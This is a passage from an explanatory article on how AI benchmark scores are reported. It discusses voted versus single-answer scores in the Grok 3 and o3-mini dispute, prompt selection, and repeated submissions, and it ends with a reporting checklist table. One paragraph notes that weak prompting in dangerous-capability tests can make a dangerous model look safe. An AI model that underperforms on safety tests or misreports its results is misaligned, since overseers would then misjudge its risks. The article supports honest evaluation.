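Both Grok models score higher than o3-mini when their answers are chosen by vote and o3-mini gives a single answer, but lower when all three models give single answers. According to Data Phoenix, an OpenAI employee objected to the comparison, and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied that xAI had followed OpenAI's own practice.

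OpenAI had published such charts. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), solid bars show single-answer accuracy and shaded regions show a majority vote over 64 samples, according to the caption. OpenAI used the same shading when it launched o3-mini. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* had already said that readers commonly missed what the shading meant.

But OpenAI's charts compared its own models. Data Phoenix points out that they showed o3-mini scoring higher with single answers than the older o1 did with a vote, whereas in xAI's chart the vote raised the new model's score and the competitor had no voted score. xAI disclosed the method, and Babuschkin was right about the format, but xAI's chart doesn't support the claim that Grok 3 beat o3-mini on AIME 2025.

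It doesn't firmly establish the opposite either, because the 2025 competition had 30 problems across two papers, and the 9.3-point gap between the single-answer scores of Grok 3 and o3-mini amounts to fewer than three problems. *Grok 3 Scales Up* also reports that Grok 3 mini in its usual mode, without voting, outperformed o3-mini (high) on AIME 2024, GPQA and LiveCodeBench.

OpenAI's own table shows how misleading it can be to compare scores from different protocols. On GPQA Diamond, o1 scored 77.3% with one answer and 78.0% with a vote over 64 answers, while the earlier o1-preview scored 73.3% and 78.3%. o1 leads by 4 points when both models give one answer, but o1-preview leads by 1 point if its voted score is compared with o1's single-answer score.

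A report can avoid the confusion by giving both figures for every model, or by comparing models only on the figure that all of them have. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* labels both figures in the text. Using a Python interpreter, o4-mini scored 99.5% on AIME 2025 with one answer and 100% with a vote over eight answers.

### When to report the best prompt

A developer who tunes one prompt for a product needs that prompt's score on held-out items, because the average over a random pool would understate the performance users get. In a fair comparison, each model gets the same number of candidate prompts and the same number of items for choosing among them.

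The argument is stronger for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks. A determined attacker will also search for prompts that work, and a test with one mediocre prompt could make a dangerous model look safe.

Scores can depend as much on repeated attempts as on the prompt. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, with 50 submissions allowed per problem. The model scored 213 points using tests and a learned scoring function to choose which programs to submit. OpenAI estimates that choosing at random would have scored 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection method, the model scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

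The 10,000-submission score depends on the contest's grader to identify the programs that work. It is therefore a reasonable guide to tasks where an attacker can see whether each attempt succeeded, such as trying to break into a server. It is a much poorer guide to tasks that allow only one attempt.

In a safety test, a low score usually makes the developer look better. Reporting only the lowest score from ten equally good templates would lower the result by 4.6 points on average, and reporting only the highest would raise it by the same amount. An evaluator who wants the maximum score should therefore decide in advance how many prompts, samples and tools to try, and report how extensive the search was. Even then, the highest score from ten prompts may be well below what an attacker could reach with a thousand.

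### What a report should state

Another team can reproduce a score only if the report describes every choice that could have changed it. Vals AI describes some of these choices for its AIME results by printing the prompt template and stating that it ran each model eight times and averaged the single-answer scores. The next table gives a fuller description for an imaginary benchmark of 500 multiple-choice items, with four templates, two forms of each item and three draws.

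| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Chance that one answer is right, for a random template and a question like those in the benchmark |
| Template pool | 40 templates, half written by people and half by a named model; full texts published |
| How the templates were drawn | Four at random, before any scoring; every item used all four |
| Augmentations | Options as printed, and one random reordering per item; no changes to the wording |
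| Model and settings | Exact version, provider and dates; temperature 0.7; caching off |
| Draws | Three per exact input |
| Grading | Software that reads the chosen letter; code published |
| Order of aggregation | Mean over draws, then item forms, then templates, then items |
| Ties | None, because there was no vote |
| Unparsed answers | Counted as wrong; number given for each template |
| Interval | 95%, covering the choice of items, templates and option orders, and decoding noise |
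| Other set-ups tried | Temperature 0 on 50 items; score reported separately |

The evaluator should also publish the result of every draw, labelled by item, template and item form, so that readers can recalculate the score with a different rule for aggregation or unreadable answers.
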